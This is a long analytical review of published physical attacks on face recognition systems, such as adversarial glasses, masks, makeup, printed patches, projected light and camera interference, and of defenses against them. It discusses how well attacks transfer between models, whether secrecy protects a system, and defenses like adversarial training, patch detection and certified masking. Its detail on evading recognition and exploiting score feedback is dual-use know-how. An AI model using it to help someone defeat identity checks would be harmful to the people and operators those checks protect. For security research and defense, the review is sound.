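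This is the most worrying of the older results for anyone who runs such a system, because it involved finished products and checks meant to catch fakes. But it lists the beaten products without giving success rates, so a phone that opened once in fifty tries would appear alongside one that opened every time. If a phone locks after five failures, an attack that works once in fifty tries would usually lock it before succeeding. The result also applies only to the software those products ran in 2023 or earlier.

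### What to check in a test

The table lists the older physical tests. The percentages in the last column measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks.

| Worn | Target and access | People and conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, 2016 | Two research networks, white-box | 3 authors, nearly still | Dodging in 80–100% of pictures, impersonation in 16–100% (0–100% with a threshold) |
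| Glasses, 2018 | Four research networks, white-box | Same 3 authors, turning their heads | Dodging in 97% of frames, impersonation in 70% without the abandoned targets |
| Infrared cap, 2018 | Face-finding software and FaceNet, white-box | 1 experimenter at a camera | No face found in five seconds, 4 of 4 near matches impersonated |
| Hat sticker, 2019 | Open ArcFace model, white-box | 10 people, full-face, even light | Similarity below 0.2 for 9 of 10 |
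| Fabric mask, 2021 | Open models, both kinds of access on image files | 30 people, imitation CCTV | 1 of 30 identified, against at least 25 in other masks |
| Makeup, 2021 | Recognition model, black-box | At least 20 people, two cameras, mock surveillance | Recognized in 1.22% of frames, against 33.73% with random makeup |
| 3D-printed pieces, 2023 | Commercial services, phones and access control, black-box | Physical tests on finished products | Products beaten, but no rate in the summary |

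The attackers in the first four rows had white-box access (second column), so their results give an upper estimate of how well an attack would work against a model the attacker cannot inspect.

The number of wearers matters more than the number of pictures. The 2018 glasses were scored on roughly 1,800 frames, but those frames came from only three people in one room. If a design worked for only 37% of the population, three randomly chosen wearers would still all succeed about one time in twenty. Researchers who test a design on themselves aren't a random sample, since they know how to wear it and want it to work. With 30 wearers, chance matters much less. One identification among 30 wearers is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 17%, and even 17% is far below the rate for ordinary masks.

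Movement is harder to judge from a summary. In the glasses tests, the wearers stayed at a fixed distance, so the pattern always covered about the same number of pixels. This reasonably represents an access gate, where people stop and look at the camera, but not a street. Sharif and colleagues wrote in 2016 that their conditions fitted some uses inside buildings and that street surveillance would be harder.

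Papers also differ in what they count as being caught. At a dodging rate of 97% per frame, the system still identifies the wearer correctly in about two of 75 frames. That might be enough for an operator who acts on a single match, but not for one who waits for repeated matches. Zolfi and colleagues counted a person as identified only when the system recognized them in a set number of frames within a short stretch of video. They also reported the share of frames in which the system recognized the person. According to the 2023 survey, that share fell from 74.83% to 5.72% with a paper version of the mask and 4.61% with the fabric version.

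Finally, the age and type of the system being attacked matter. Wang and colleagues surveyed 40 papers and found that physical attacks concentrate on "classic" models, because security research lags behind the development of new ones. The phones they name as test devices, including the iPhone 11 and the Samsung Galaxy S10, went on sale in 2019. They list 26 studies done in controlled laboratory settings and only four that tested complete systems in less controlled settings. Three of those four are the studies of the fabric mask, the makeup and the 3D-printed pieces.

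No shared test exists to correct for these differences. Wang and colleagues complain that lighting, distance, angle and background vary so much between papers that even results that use the same measure are hard to compare. Two years later, Wei and colleagues still found no standard benchmark that combined video from several angles, different kinds of sensor and liveness checks in varied light. They also noted a lack of tests for what happens when an operator changes the threshold, and for whether a design, such as a printed mask, still works after washing and wear.

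### Conspicuousness, cost and reliability

Wang and colleagues rate the materials low, medium or high on several qualities. They judge stickers to be cheap, simple and reliable in varied conditions, but people notice them. Glasses and masks attract less attention. Makeup looks more natural, but it takes more skill and money and its effect is less stable. Infrared light is invisible to bystanders, but the equipment is expensive and complicated. Projected light requires precise calibration and gives inconsistent results.

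These ratings are informed opinions, because no common test exists from which to calculate them. The general pattern is still plausible, since each step toward a less visible attack has made the attack harder to carry out. A conspicuous disguise is less of a problem for a thief alone with a stolen phone than for a protester who has to walk through a crowd in it.

Wei and colleagues argue that legality, suspicion and unwanted attention determine whether anyone can use a design in public, however well it fools the software. They found that even papers proposing inconspicuous designs mostly rely on argument instead of measurement. The study with 301 participants is unusual because it tested how a design looks to people. Its result was mixed, since participants still found the attack glasses less convincing than ordinary ones.

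Published costs can also mislead. The 2016 team put the price of printing a pair of glasses at about $0.22, which covers the paper and ink but not the hours of computing, the expertise to design the pattern or, above all, complete access to the target system. The infrared cap required a person to sit in front of a camera and adjust the cap for each new target. *Adversarial Camouflage* similarly criticizes recent physical attacks for often needing fabrication, equipment or tailoring to one person. An attacker who wants many successes has to repeat that tailoring for every wearer or target, so a pattern that anyone can wear, like the one on the fabric mask, takes much less work per use.

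### New forms since 2025

Some recent attacks leave nothing on the face. ProjAttacker, from 2025, projects a computed mask of light onto it. Wei and colleagues single out ProjAttacker and the 3D-printed pieces because both account for how a camera will alter the design, which they say narrows the gap between success on a computer and success in front of a camera. Their survey also describes an attack that sends an invisible laser into the camera's sensor.

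*Ghost Attack* (2026) uses Pepper's Ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion that makes a reflection seem to hang in the air. The reflection appears between the camera and the face. The researchers report high success rates on five recognition models. They also report that the attack got past both presentation attack detection and software that looks for morphs, which are images blending two people's faces, at the same time. The test images represent 100 identities, far more than the three authors who wore the first glasses. However, the targets are again open-source models, and the setup requires control of the space in front of the camera, which a passer-by on a street does not have.

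*Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) tests an attack on the camera itself. The researchers displayed photographs from a public collection on a laptop screen, instead of using live faces, and photographed the screen with and without interference. They chose this method so that every test would contain the same physical noise and other laboratories could repeat it easily. The method isolates the effect of the interference, but it cannot show what would happen with a moving person at a real checkpoint.

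Older forms of attack are also still developing. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch whose designers could query the model but did not need to see inside it. When people wore the patch on video, most examples scored higher against unrelated faces than against the wearer's own stored image, which the researchers counted as success. This result moves the wearer down a ranked list of matches, but she may still trigger an alert, depending on the threshold.

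Ten years of published attacks are strong evidence that face recognition is not generally immune to physical evasion. Researchers have moved from paper frames to fabric, makeup, printed relief, reflections and interference, and each time some models have failed, including models much better than those of 2016. The papers do not show how many other ideas failed, since an attack that never worked is unlikely to be published.

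The published attacks are much weaker evidence about a particular system in use today. To estimate how often a stranger could beat a bank's current face check, a test would need many ordinary wearers with no inside access. It would also need to use the product's current version at the bank's own threshold, and include the same people without the disguise. The fabric mask study had many ordinary wearers and compared them with and without the disguise, and the study of 3D-printed pieces used commercial products, but none of the tests described here met all of these conditions.

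## Whether an attack works on a system it was not designed for

An attacker who cannot inspect a bank's face recognition system has to design a disguise using another model, called a surrogate, and hope it also works on the bank's system. Most early tests of glasses, caps and hat stickers did not check whether disguises transferred this way, so their value for judging a real system depends on how much of an attack's effect carries over from one model to another.

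### Why attacks transfer

During training, a model picks up any signal that helps it sort images, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that some of these signals are useful but easy to disrupt. They made tiny changes to images so that a standard model put each one in the wrong class, then labeled each image with that wrong class. To a person, the images looked mislabeled, like a picture of a dog labeled "cat". Yet a new model trained only on these images sorted unaltered images with good accuracy, so the tiny changes must have carried real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues argue that separately trained models are likely to learn similar fragile signals, so an attack on those signals will affect all of them. They allow that attacks may have other causes too.

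Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compare attacks that alter the input with attacks that alter the numbers a model computes from it. For *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, they trained ten image classifiers of the same design on the same pictures, changing only the random starting point. Altered images that fooled some of the classifiers worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Alterations to the internal numbers mostly failed to transfer, because two models can give the same answers while representing an image differently. Glasses and face paint change the input, so they can transfer. But transfer is easiest between models as similar as these ten, and a bank's model may differ from the attacker's surrogate in almost every respect.

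Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what determines how much of the effect carries over. For small changes to an image, their result comes to

rise in the target's error ≈ ε × G × cos θ

Here ε is the size of the change to the image, and G is the target's fragility, or how steeply its error rises when the image changes in the most damaging direction. This direction differs between models, and θ is the angle between the surrogate's direction and the target's. A white-box attacker works on the target itself, so θ is 0 and cos θ is 1.

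Suppose a fragile model has a G of 10 and the surrogate resembles it poorly, with a cos θ of 0.3. The attack raises this model's error by 3ε. If a sturdier model has a G of 2 and the surrogate resembles it closely, with a cos θ of 0.9, the attack raises its error by only 1.8ε. A disguise can therefore raise the error of a fragile model more than that of a sturdy one, even when the sturdy model is much more like the surrogate.

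Demontis and colleagues add that an attack transfers badly if it exploits a quirk that the surrogate would lose when retrained on a different sample of images. Their evasion experiments on handwritten digits and Android malware supported the analysis. The formula is less exact for glasses or paint, which greatly change many pixels, but it helps explain several results on faces.

*StyleAT* (2026), a paper on defending face recognition, measures transfer with a simple score, an attack's success rate on other models divided by its white-box success rate. An attack that works 80% of the time on its own model and 20% of the time on others scores 0.25. The score can mislead without the underlying rates, since an attack that works 5% of the time on every model scores a perfect 1.

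### What the attacker has to match

*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the target's architecture (the layout of its network) or its training images. The researchers attacked five networks, each of which matched each face to one of 100 names, by drawing stickers, glasses and masks onto image files. The table shows how often dodging succeeded in four of their tests.

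| Simulated accessory and target | Attacker knows neither | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker, FaceNet | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| Glasses, FaceNet | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| Glasses, largest ArcFace network | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |
| Mask, largest ArcFace network | 26% | 36% | 54% | 99% |

Knowing the training data hardly helped attackers, while knowing the architecture helped enormously against FaceNet and a good deal against ArcFace. But the experiment may exaggerate the role of architecture, because Tong and colleagues built each network by adding a final layer to a publicly available trained model. A surrogate with the right architecture would therefore have shared most of its starting parameters with the target. If that explains the result, building a product on a model that anyone can download is riskier for a defender than revealing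 the network's layout.

The low figures in the second column are little reassurance to operators. Tong and colleagues tested systems that compare a score with a threshold, as most products do. When the attacker knew nothing about the target system, simulated glasses defeated FaceNet 54% of the time and masks did so 62% of the time. This is probably because a dodger only has to lower one score to get under a threshold, but on a fixed roster has to score below somebody else. However, these rates count every missed match, including any that an ordinary mask would have caused.

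An attacker who has the right recognition model may still be wrong about how the system prepares the image for it. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, used the same ArcFace model for attacker and target but varied the software that finds and crops the face. They tested three digital dodging attacks on 3,000 photographs of 300 people. The attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time when both sides used the same face detector, but as little as 22% of the time when the detectors differed. The method of shrinking the image to the standard size made almost no difference.

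The 22% was the worst case for the attacker, and success stayed above 90% with many other pairs of detectors. Detectors that drew similar boxes around the face tended to preserve more of the attack, though the relationship was weak. Croft and colleagues also modified the attacks to allow for several detectors, which raised one success rate from 66% to 90%. An unusual detector is therefore less of an obstacle to an attacker who has planned for it. The study did not test worn objects, and a physical object may disturb face detection in other ways.

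Whether a changed similarity score produces a wrong answer depends on the operator's threshold. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) produced synthetic face images meant to match a chosen person while looking like somebody else, and submitted them to Amazon's commercial face-matching service. In two tests using images prepared without access to the service, 48% and 24% matched at its default threshold of 0.80. At 0.99, which Amazon recommends for police work, only 7% and 2% did. A stricter threshold makes dodging easier, because the attacker is trying to avoid a match.

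### Ten models and twenty painted faces

*Adversarial Camouflage* tested the same face paint on ten models, so all these influences can be examined together. The researchers took 1,120 photographs of 20 people with bare faces, with a random pattern and with two computed patterns, in five poses and at two distances. They had chosen the patterns using simulations, including one in which an image generator added each pattern to photographs of 32 other people.

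The table gives each model's accuracy at recognizing photographs of the same person when the strongest pattern was present. The researchers prepared this pattern on TransFace. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighboring areas of an image, while transformers can relate distant parts of the face directly.

| Model | Type | Computed pattern, generated images | Random pattern, painted | Computed pattern, painted |
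|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | Convolutional | 0.162 | 0.908 | 0.487 |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | Convolutional | 0.035 | 0.900 | 0.553 |
| IResNet50, trained on synthetic SFace images | Convolutional | 0.041 | 0.902 | 0.680 |
| IResNet50, trained on synthetic IDiff-Face images | Convolutional | 0.365 | 0.907 | 0.787 |
| IResNet50, trained on real photographs | Convolutional | 0.310 | 0.957 | 0.801 |
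| TransFace | Transformer | 0.497 | 0.971 | 0.907 |
| SwinFace | Transformer | 0.487 | 0.985 | 0.941 |
| EdgeFace | Transformer | 0.442 | 0.984 | 0.944 |
| IResNet100 | Convolutional | 0.117 | 0.984 | 0.950 |
| IResNet18 | Convolutional | 0.168 | 0.990 | 0.972 |
| Average | | 0.262 | 0.949 | 0.802 |

The models' average accuracy was 0.995 on bare faces and 0.802 on faces with the computed paint, so they missed about one comparison in five instead of one in 200. Random paint alone lowered accuracy to 0.949, so the computed design accounts for the further drop to 0.802, or about 15 percentage points.

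The pattern reduced the accuracy of all ten models by more than random paint did, so it did transfer. But it did not work best on the model it was prepared on. In the generated images, TransFace kept the highest accuracy of the ten, while the FaceNet model trained on CASIA-WebFace almost stopped working. The target's fragility mattered more than its resemblance to the surrogate, which the formula from Demontis and colleagues allows. In an earlier simulation, this FaceNet model averaged 0.844 across 100 random patterns but fell to 0.270 on the worst, while TransFace never fell below 0.970.

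Neither architecture nor training data alone explains the differences in accuracy. TransFace and three of the IResNet models were trained on the same real photographs, yet their accuracy on the computed paint ranged from 0.801 to 0.972. The three IResNet50 models share an architecture but were trained on different images, and their accuracy ranged from 0.680 to 0.801.

Roughly a quarter of the design's effect remained on real faces. In the generated images, average accuracy was 0.880 with the same random pattern and 0.262 with the computed one, a gap of about 62 points. On real faces the gap was 15 points. A cruder simulation, which laid the flat pattern over photographs and used only four models, had predicted an accuracy of 0.292, close to the figure from the generated images but far from the result on real faces.

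Some of that loss may come from the photographs rather than the paint. The researchers took all the pictures of each person on one day, in consistent light and at high quality, which makes recognition easier. The models were about 99.5% accurate on unpainted faces in both settings, but that figure does not show how far the scores were above the threshold. The paint noticeably lowered the typical score, but did not always push scores below the threshold. On a dim street, where scores start lower, the same paint might cause more misses.

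Simulation ranked the patterns correctly in *Adversarial Camouflage*, but it ranked the models poorly for the strongest pattern, even though the paper concludes that it generally puts both in the right order. Of the ten models, IResNet100 was the third most damaged in the generated images but the second least damaged on painted faces. IResNet18 moved from the more damaged half to least damaged. The rank correlation between the simulated and physical results is only about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A defender who used simulated attacks to choose between two models could easily pick the worse one.

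The results are encouraging for models newer than FaceNet. All three transformers and the largest convolutional model stayed above 0.90. But IResNet18, the smallest model in its family, did best, so neither size nor the change to transformers can fully explain the results. The two FaceNet models and the two trained on synthetic faces did worst, which suggests that better training data may have helped the others. Ten models and one pattern are too few to settle the matter, and none of the models was released in 2026.

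Several participants also reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore a computed pattern. The researchers suggest that phones use strict thresholds because accepting a stranger is such a serious error. If so, a modest drop in the owner's score could be enough for a rejection. The reports provide evidence about finished products, which the ten models cannot, but they are anecdotes without a count of attempts or a comparison with random paint. They also describe phones failing to unlock for their owners, which is an inconvenience, and give no reason to think a phone would unlock for a thief.

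For the same reason, the researchers expected more success against searches of very large collections, such as India's Aadhaar identity database. That is plausible if the operator acts only on scores above a threshold, but less so if the operator reviews a ranked list.

### When the target is simply weak

FaceNet's fragility also affects the most striking claim of transfer among recent physical tests. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, ten people wore a printed patch while walking toward a camera, indoors and outdoors. The patch was prepared on an ArcFace model, which misidentified the wearers in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, which was not used to prepare it, misidentified them in 92% to 99%. Dividing the second rate by the first, as *StyleAT* does, gives about 1.4 to 1.5, so the attack appears stronger on the model it was not designed for.

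The paper's tests on image files suggest a simpler explanation, that an ordinary patch could produce most of the apparent transfer to FaceNet. A comparison patch that had not been computed as an attack defeated FaceNet in 64% to 68% of cases, but ArcFace in only about 6%. The computed patch raised the rate on FaceNet to about 86%, so its design added roughly 20 points there, compared with 63 to 75 points on ArcFace. The physical tests did not include the comparison patch, so they cannot show how much the design contributed when people wore the computed patch.

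The paper acknowledges that its sample of ten people is small, that both models are convolutional and that it tested no commercial system. An attack that works on FaceNet and ArcFace could still fail on a transformer, as the paint mostly did.

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics that tested attacks on models submitted by other teams instead of on a single convenient target. The organizers prepared the attacks on a public ArcFace model and ran them against four entries, whose builders did not know which attacks would appear. All of the attacks altered image files.

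Against the winning entry, two kinds of computed attack succeeded at dodging 14% and 41% of the time, and at impersonation 6% and 20% of the time. Two cruder methods caused far more failures. Covering parts of the face made the entry miss a true match 71% of the time, and corrupting the pixel values did so 82% of the time. Keeping the model secret offers little protection against these cruder methods, because the attacker needs neither knowledge of the model nor a surrogate for it.

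The winning team used a FaceNet model and blurred each image slightly before recognition. The same combination of architecture and training images fell to 0.553 on painted faces. Blurring removes much of the fine detail that the computed attacks depended on, but probably not broad bands of paint. A model can therefore resist one type of transferred attack well and another badly.

Tremoço and colleagues report that dodging was easier than impersonation for every team. Their figures support this for three of the four entries, but the fourth was slightly more vulnerable to impersonation. That entry was poor at recognition even without an attack, with an equal error rate of 39%. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where a system misses true matches as often as it accepts strangers, and random guessing would give 50%. Even the winner's rate was 4%. The entrants had to use limited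 training data, and their results are weak evidence of the absolute risk to a commercial product.

### Matching services and complete products

A commercial face comparison service provides a fair test of transfer because its model is unknown. Researchers often describe this as a test in the real world, but the service just receives two image files and returns a score for how alike the faces are. The test leaves out most of what an attacker encounters at a gate or on a phone, including the camera, the check for a live face and the limit on attempts.

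Some of these tests do not count wrong decisions. *Flux-Guard* (2026), which alters photographs to protect people's identities, reports the average confidence scores returned by two Chinese services, Face++ and Aliyun. An average of 70 could mean that every image scored 70, or that half scored 95 and half 45. If the operator's threshold is 80, the attack fails every time in the first case and works half the time in the second.

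Kim and colleagues did count decisions, and their rates of transfer to a service varied so much between collections of photographs that testing only one could have been misleading. The synthetic images that matched at rates of 48% and 24% used targets from one collection. On another, called FairFace, the same approach had a success rate of essentially zero. When the researchers could use scores returned by the service, success on FairFace rose above 90%.

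In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on both a matching service and a complete camera. Five volunteers held a phone near their faces while it displayed a computed image. The researchers tried each method 125 times on a commercial face recognition camera whose workings they did not know. Their two new designs made the camera give the wrong identity in 48% and 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier designs shown on the same phone. A blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent correct recognition.

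On Face++, the same five designs produced average similarity scores between 0.755 and 0.804. The best design's score was within 0.05 of the others, but on the camera it was about twice as successful as the earlier designs. The camera results would have been hard to predict from the Face++ scores alone.

The camera test is good evidence that an attack can work on a finished product without inside knowledge, but it involved only five people. Also, the attack made the system fail to recognize an authorized user, which would not get an intruder through a door. If the attack worked 56% of the time at each camera and the results were independent, a person would pass ten watchlist cameras unrecognized only about 0.3% of the time.

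| Test | What it tested | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Flux-Guard* | Two matching services | Average confidence scores | No rate of wrong decisions |
| Kim and colleagues, without returned scores | Amazon's matching service | Matches at the default threshold | About 0% to 48% on two photo collections |
| Leonenkova and colleagues | Complete commercial camera | Wrong identities in 125 trials per method | 48% and 56% for the new designs |
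| *Adversarial Camouflage* | Participants' own phones | Informal reports | Several owners locked out, no rate |

Kim and colleagues also tested complete dating apps that ask users to verify themselves on camera. They uploaded synthetic profile pictures generated from their own selfies, then passed the live check with their real faces and received verification badges. This matters for romance fraud because the person behind a verified profile may look nothing like the picture. The researchers showed the camera their undisguised faces and the deception was in the stored image, so this is not an example of physical evasion.

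### Does keeping the model secret protect it?

The fact that some attacks transfer to other systems is not enough to show that hiding a model fails to protect it, though people who warn against relying on secrecy often make this argument.

It assumes that an attacker can find a good enough surrogate. That is easy when a product uses an open-source model, as *City Sentinel* does. It can also be easy when the model is secret but for sale. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) studies face images that each match an unusually large number of people. Its attacker pays no more than $100 to use the same commercial service as the target. With 5 to 30 tries, such images impersonated someone successfully 1.75 to 9.5 times as often as a stranger making no special effort.

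Those multiples apply to a very small starting chance. If a system accepts one stranger in 10,000, a stranger with 30 independent tries gets in about 0.3% of the time. The largest multiple reported at that setting, 8.17, would raise the chance to about 2.4%. Secrecy about the service did not prevent the attack in this case, but the threshold and the limit on tries still provided most of their protection. An attacker can learn less about a model that a phone maker trains itself and sells no access to.

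The argument also assumes that success on the surrogate predicts success on the target. It often does for older and weaker targets such as FaceNet, but it mostly did not for the stronger models in *Adversarial Camouflage* once the pattern was on skin. Simulated glasses succeeded against the largest ArcFace network 98% of the time when the attacker knew the system and 3% of the time when the attacker did not, so secrecy appears to offer some protection.

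The argument also assumes that the attacker can do without feedback. The FairFace result is the strongest evidence against it, because success depended almost entirely on seeing the service's scores. An operator can remove that help by returning only "accept" or "reject", though Kim and colleagues suggest that European rules on explaining automated decisions might stand in the way. They mention adding noise to the scores as an alternative, with some loss of accuracy. Limits on requests help less against a patient attacker. The patch worn by ten people took about 10,000 queries to prepare, which would take a little over eight hours at 20 a minute, the cap on one free service.

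Finally, the argument leaves out the value of partial protection, which depends on the number of attempts and the harm from each success. Suppose secrecy and a strict threshold limit the success rate of transferred attacks to 2%, the lower of the rates that Kim and colleagues measured at a threshold of 0.99. A building that faces one serious intruder a year might accept that risk if a guard also watches the door. A bank that faces 10,000 fraudulent applications would let about 200 through.

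## Defenses built into the recognition model, and how to test them

Keeping a model secret and setting a strict threshold make attacks harder, but they don't change how easily the model itself is fooled. Researchers have tried to change that in four main ways: training the model on disguised faces, detecting suspicious regions of the image, removing and repairing those regions, and processing the image so that there is a proven limit on what a disguise can do. Most tests of these defenses used image files instead of people in front of cameras.

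### Training on disguised faces

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors on labeled photographs. Adversarial training does the same with photographs that the designer has altered to cause the largest possible error. Its objective is

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

where f is the network, θ its parameters, x a photograph, y the correct name and δ an alteration. L measures the error on one photograph, E is the average over all of them, and Δ is the set of alterations the designer considers. The inner part looks for the worst alteration in Δ, and the outer part looks for parameters that keep the error low even then.

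Suppose one version of a network has an average error of 0.1 on plain photographs and 2.0 on photographs with worst-case disguises, while another has errors of 0.2 and 0.5. Ordinary training would favor the first version, and adversarial training would favor the second. None of these errors measures how either version handles alterations outside Δ.

Designers had usually defined Δ as a set of tiny changes to every pixel. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) showed that training on such changes protects poorly against glasses, which change a few pixels a lot. They drew the 2016 glasses of Sharif and colleagues onto photographs of ten people. The best network trained on tiny changes correctly identified fewer than 40% of the faces under a strong attack and fewer than 70% without any attack.

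Wu and colleagues then trained a network on rectangles instead. For each photograph, their software looked for the most damaging place to put a rectangle covering about 10% of the picture, filled the rectangle with a computed pattern, and adjusted the network to still name the person correctly. The resulting network resisted the glasses far better than the others, although it had not trained on glasses. Tong and colleagues later put the improvement at 80%.

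A test with a simulated square patch measured how far the protection extended. The table gives the share of faces each network identified correctly.

| Share of the picture under the patch | Ordinary network | Network trained on rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 80.7% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 97.8% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 97.2% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 81.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 24.2% |

The protection held for patches up to 50% larger than the training rectangle, then collapsed between patch sizes of 20% and 25%. It did not reduce accuracy on unaltered faces, but the model only had to distinguish ten people, which is easy. On traffic signs, the version that best resisted stickers lowered accuracy on unaltered signs from 98.7% to 92.5%.

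This defense raises no alarms and adds no time at the camera, because the finished network runs like any other. Training takes more computation, since the software has to compute an attack on every photograph. A shortcut that examined only 30 promising positions for the rectangle gave slightly weaker protection.

The main weakness is that nobody can put every disguise into Δ. When Tong and colleagues retrained five networks on rectangles, simulated face masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of them. Against the fifth, FaceNet, their success rate fell from 100% to 24%, but glasses and stickers remained considerably more effective. VGGFace, an older network, showed the opposite pattern, so a network's good result against glasses is little evidence that it resists masks. Two of the three researchers who proposed the training took part in this retest, which makes its negative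 result more credible.

### Detecting suspicious regions

A detector leaves the recognition model as it is and looks for signs of an attack in the image. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, turned an attack's strength against it. A patch designed to work in many pictures should keep working when the defender pastes it into new ones. SentiNet checks for this in four steps:

1. A heatmap marks the parts of the image that most influenced the network's answer. The software discards parts that also support other plausible answers.
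2. The software pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean pictures and counts how many of them now get the same answer as the suspicious image.
3. It repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's content. If the network's confidence drops, the region may have caused errors just by covering things up.
4. It compares both measurements with those from ordinary images and raises an alarm if they are unusual.

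In the physical test, the researchers filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. SentiNet caught the patch in 93.7% of 541 frames and raised false alarms in 9.8% of 610 frames without it. A majority vote over every ten frames gave the right result throughout both videos. But all 1,151 frames show the same banana, with or without the same patch, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,151 independent images would be.

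A false-alarm rate of 9.8% would be a serious problem on a street. If the software checked one frame of each of the 38,000 people who passed the Oxford Street cameras in a day, it would raise about 3,700 false alarms. Voting over several frames would reduce that number but multiply the computing time, which was about 2.5 seconds per image on the hardware of the time. That delay may be acceptable at a door. Dividing the image into segments took three quarters of the computing time, and Chou and colleagues avoided faster methods because attackers can manipulate them.

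SentiNet also caught 365 of 368 attacks on a face recognition network, but these attacks relied on tampering with the network in advance, not on disguises. The tampering made the network return a chosen name when a small square appeared in the picture.

SentiNet assumes that the suspicious region is small, in one piece and reusable. Glasses made for one wearer may have little effect when pasted onto other people's pictures, so SentiNet could miss them. It also works poorly on large objects, because even harmless ones cover enough of a test picture to cause errors. Zolfi and colleagues tested a fabric mask that is reusable but covers about half the face.

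Xie, Luo and Lu (2023), in *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems*, designed a simpler detector specifically for faces. They report that it outperformed other methods even when the attack targeted both the recognition model and the detector.

Wu and colleagues object that even a perfect detector doesn't settle what to do with the image it flags. A phone can simply refuse the face and ask for a passcode. When a street camera flags Ana's glasses, the operator has a reason to look at her more closely but still doesn't know who she is.

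### Removing and repairing them

*DIFFender* (2023) describes a defense that tries to find the patch and also recover the face. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones.

An earlier defense added noise to the whole picture and had such a generator clean it. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024) found in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, an extended version of the *DIFFender* work, that no amount of noise worked against patches, because a little left the patch in place and a lot changed the rest of the picture. At a middle level, however, the generator restored the ordinary parts of the picture consistently, while its results varied where there was a patch.

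DIFFender uses this difference to find the patch. It cleans the picture twice, once guided by a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once without a prompt, and compares the results. It does this three times, averages the differences, marks the region where they are largest and widens it slightly. The generator then redraws that region, and the recognition model receives the repaired picture.

On a standard collection of face photographs, FaceNet with this defense recognized every face when there was no attack. It recognized 81.1% under an attack that computed both the pattern and the position of a patch, and 60.7% under one that only chose where to put ordinary-looking stickers. The researchers suggest that patches stand out because they are more complex than natural images or appear where they do not belong. The stickers may have reduced recognition more because they are natural images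 and so lack that extra complexity.

The perfect score on plain photographs suggests that false alarms did little harm in this test. It is harder to judge how much computing DIFFender requires. It saves time by cleaning each picture in one step instead of many, but it still has to make six cleaned versions to find the patch and then repair the picture.

For face recognition, the more basic limitation is that the generator has no information about what is under the patch. It can fill in a plausible cheek, and if the sticker is small, the rest of the face may be enough for a match. If the disguise covers the eyes or the lower half of the face, the generator has to invent features that normally help identify the person.

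### Proving that no patch can work

The evidence for all three kinds of defense is experimental, so an untried attack may defeat them. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer on a given image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) achieved this for patches by covering parts of the image in two rounds.

In a simplified example, a strip of ten pixels shows Ana, and an attacker may change any two neighboring pixels. The defender has three masks that each blank out four pixels. Mask A covers pixels 1 to 4, mask B covers 4 to 7, and mask C covers 7 to 10. At least one mask hides both altered pixels, wherever they are. In this example, the attacker alters pixels 5 and 6, and the network now labels the strip "Ben".

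| Masks applied | Are altered pixels visible? | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Ben |
| B | No | Ana |
| C | Yes | Ben |
| B and A | No | Ana |
| B and C | No | Ana |

In the first round, the software applies each mask alone. The answers disagree, and a simple vote would choose Ben. In the second round, the software keeps mask B, which produced the minority answer, Ana, and adds each of the other masks in turn. The answer is still Ana every time, so the software accepts it. The same check would reject a false minority answer. If only mask A had produced "Ben", adding mask B would have hidden the patch and changed the answer to Ana.

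The proof has one condition, which the defender checks on Ana's unaltered picture. The network must name her correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks. If it does, the software cannot return a wrong name, whichever way it reaches its answer:

- If all the single-mask answers agree, they must be Ana, because one of the masks hides the patch.
- If a minority answer survives the second round, it must be Ana, because one of the second masks hides the patch and gives that answer.
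- If no minority answer survives, the software returns the majority answer. Ana cannot have been in the minority, because her answer would have survived, so the majority answer is Ana.

The argument does not depend on the patch's pattern or on what the attacker knows. But its condition is hard to meet, because with masks A and C in place, the network has to recognize Ana from pixels 5 and 6 alone. Xiang and colleagues normally used 36 masks, so they had to check 666 single masks and pairs for each picture. To guard against a patch covering 2% of the picture, each mask had to cover about 8%.

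Certified accuracy is the share of labeled test pictures that pass all these checks. It is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, as *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains. On ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, PatchCleanser with masks sized for a 2% patch had an ordinary accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defense. Certified accuracy was much lower and depended on the patch.

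| What the attacker may add | Certified accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| One square covering 1% of the picture | 66.4% |
| One square covering 2% | 62.1% |
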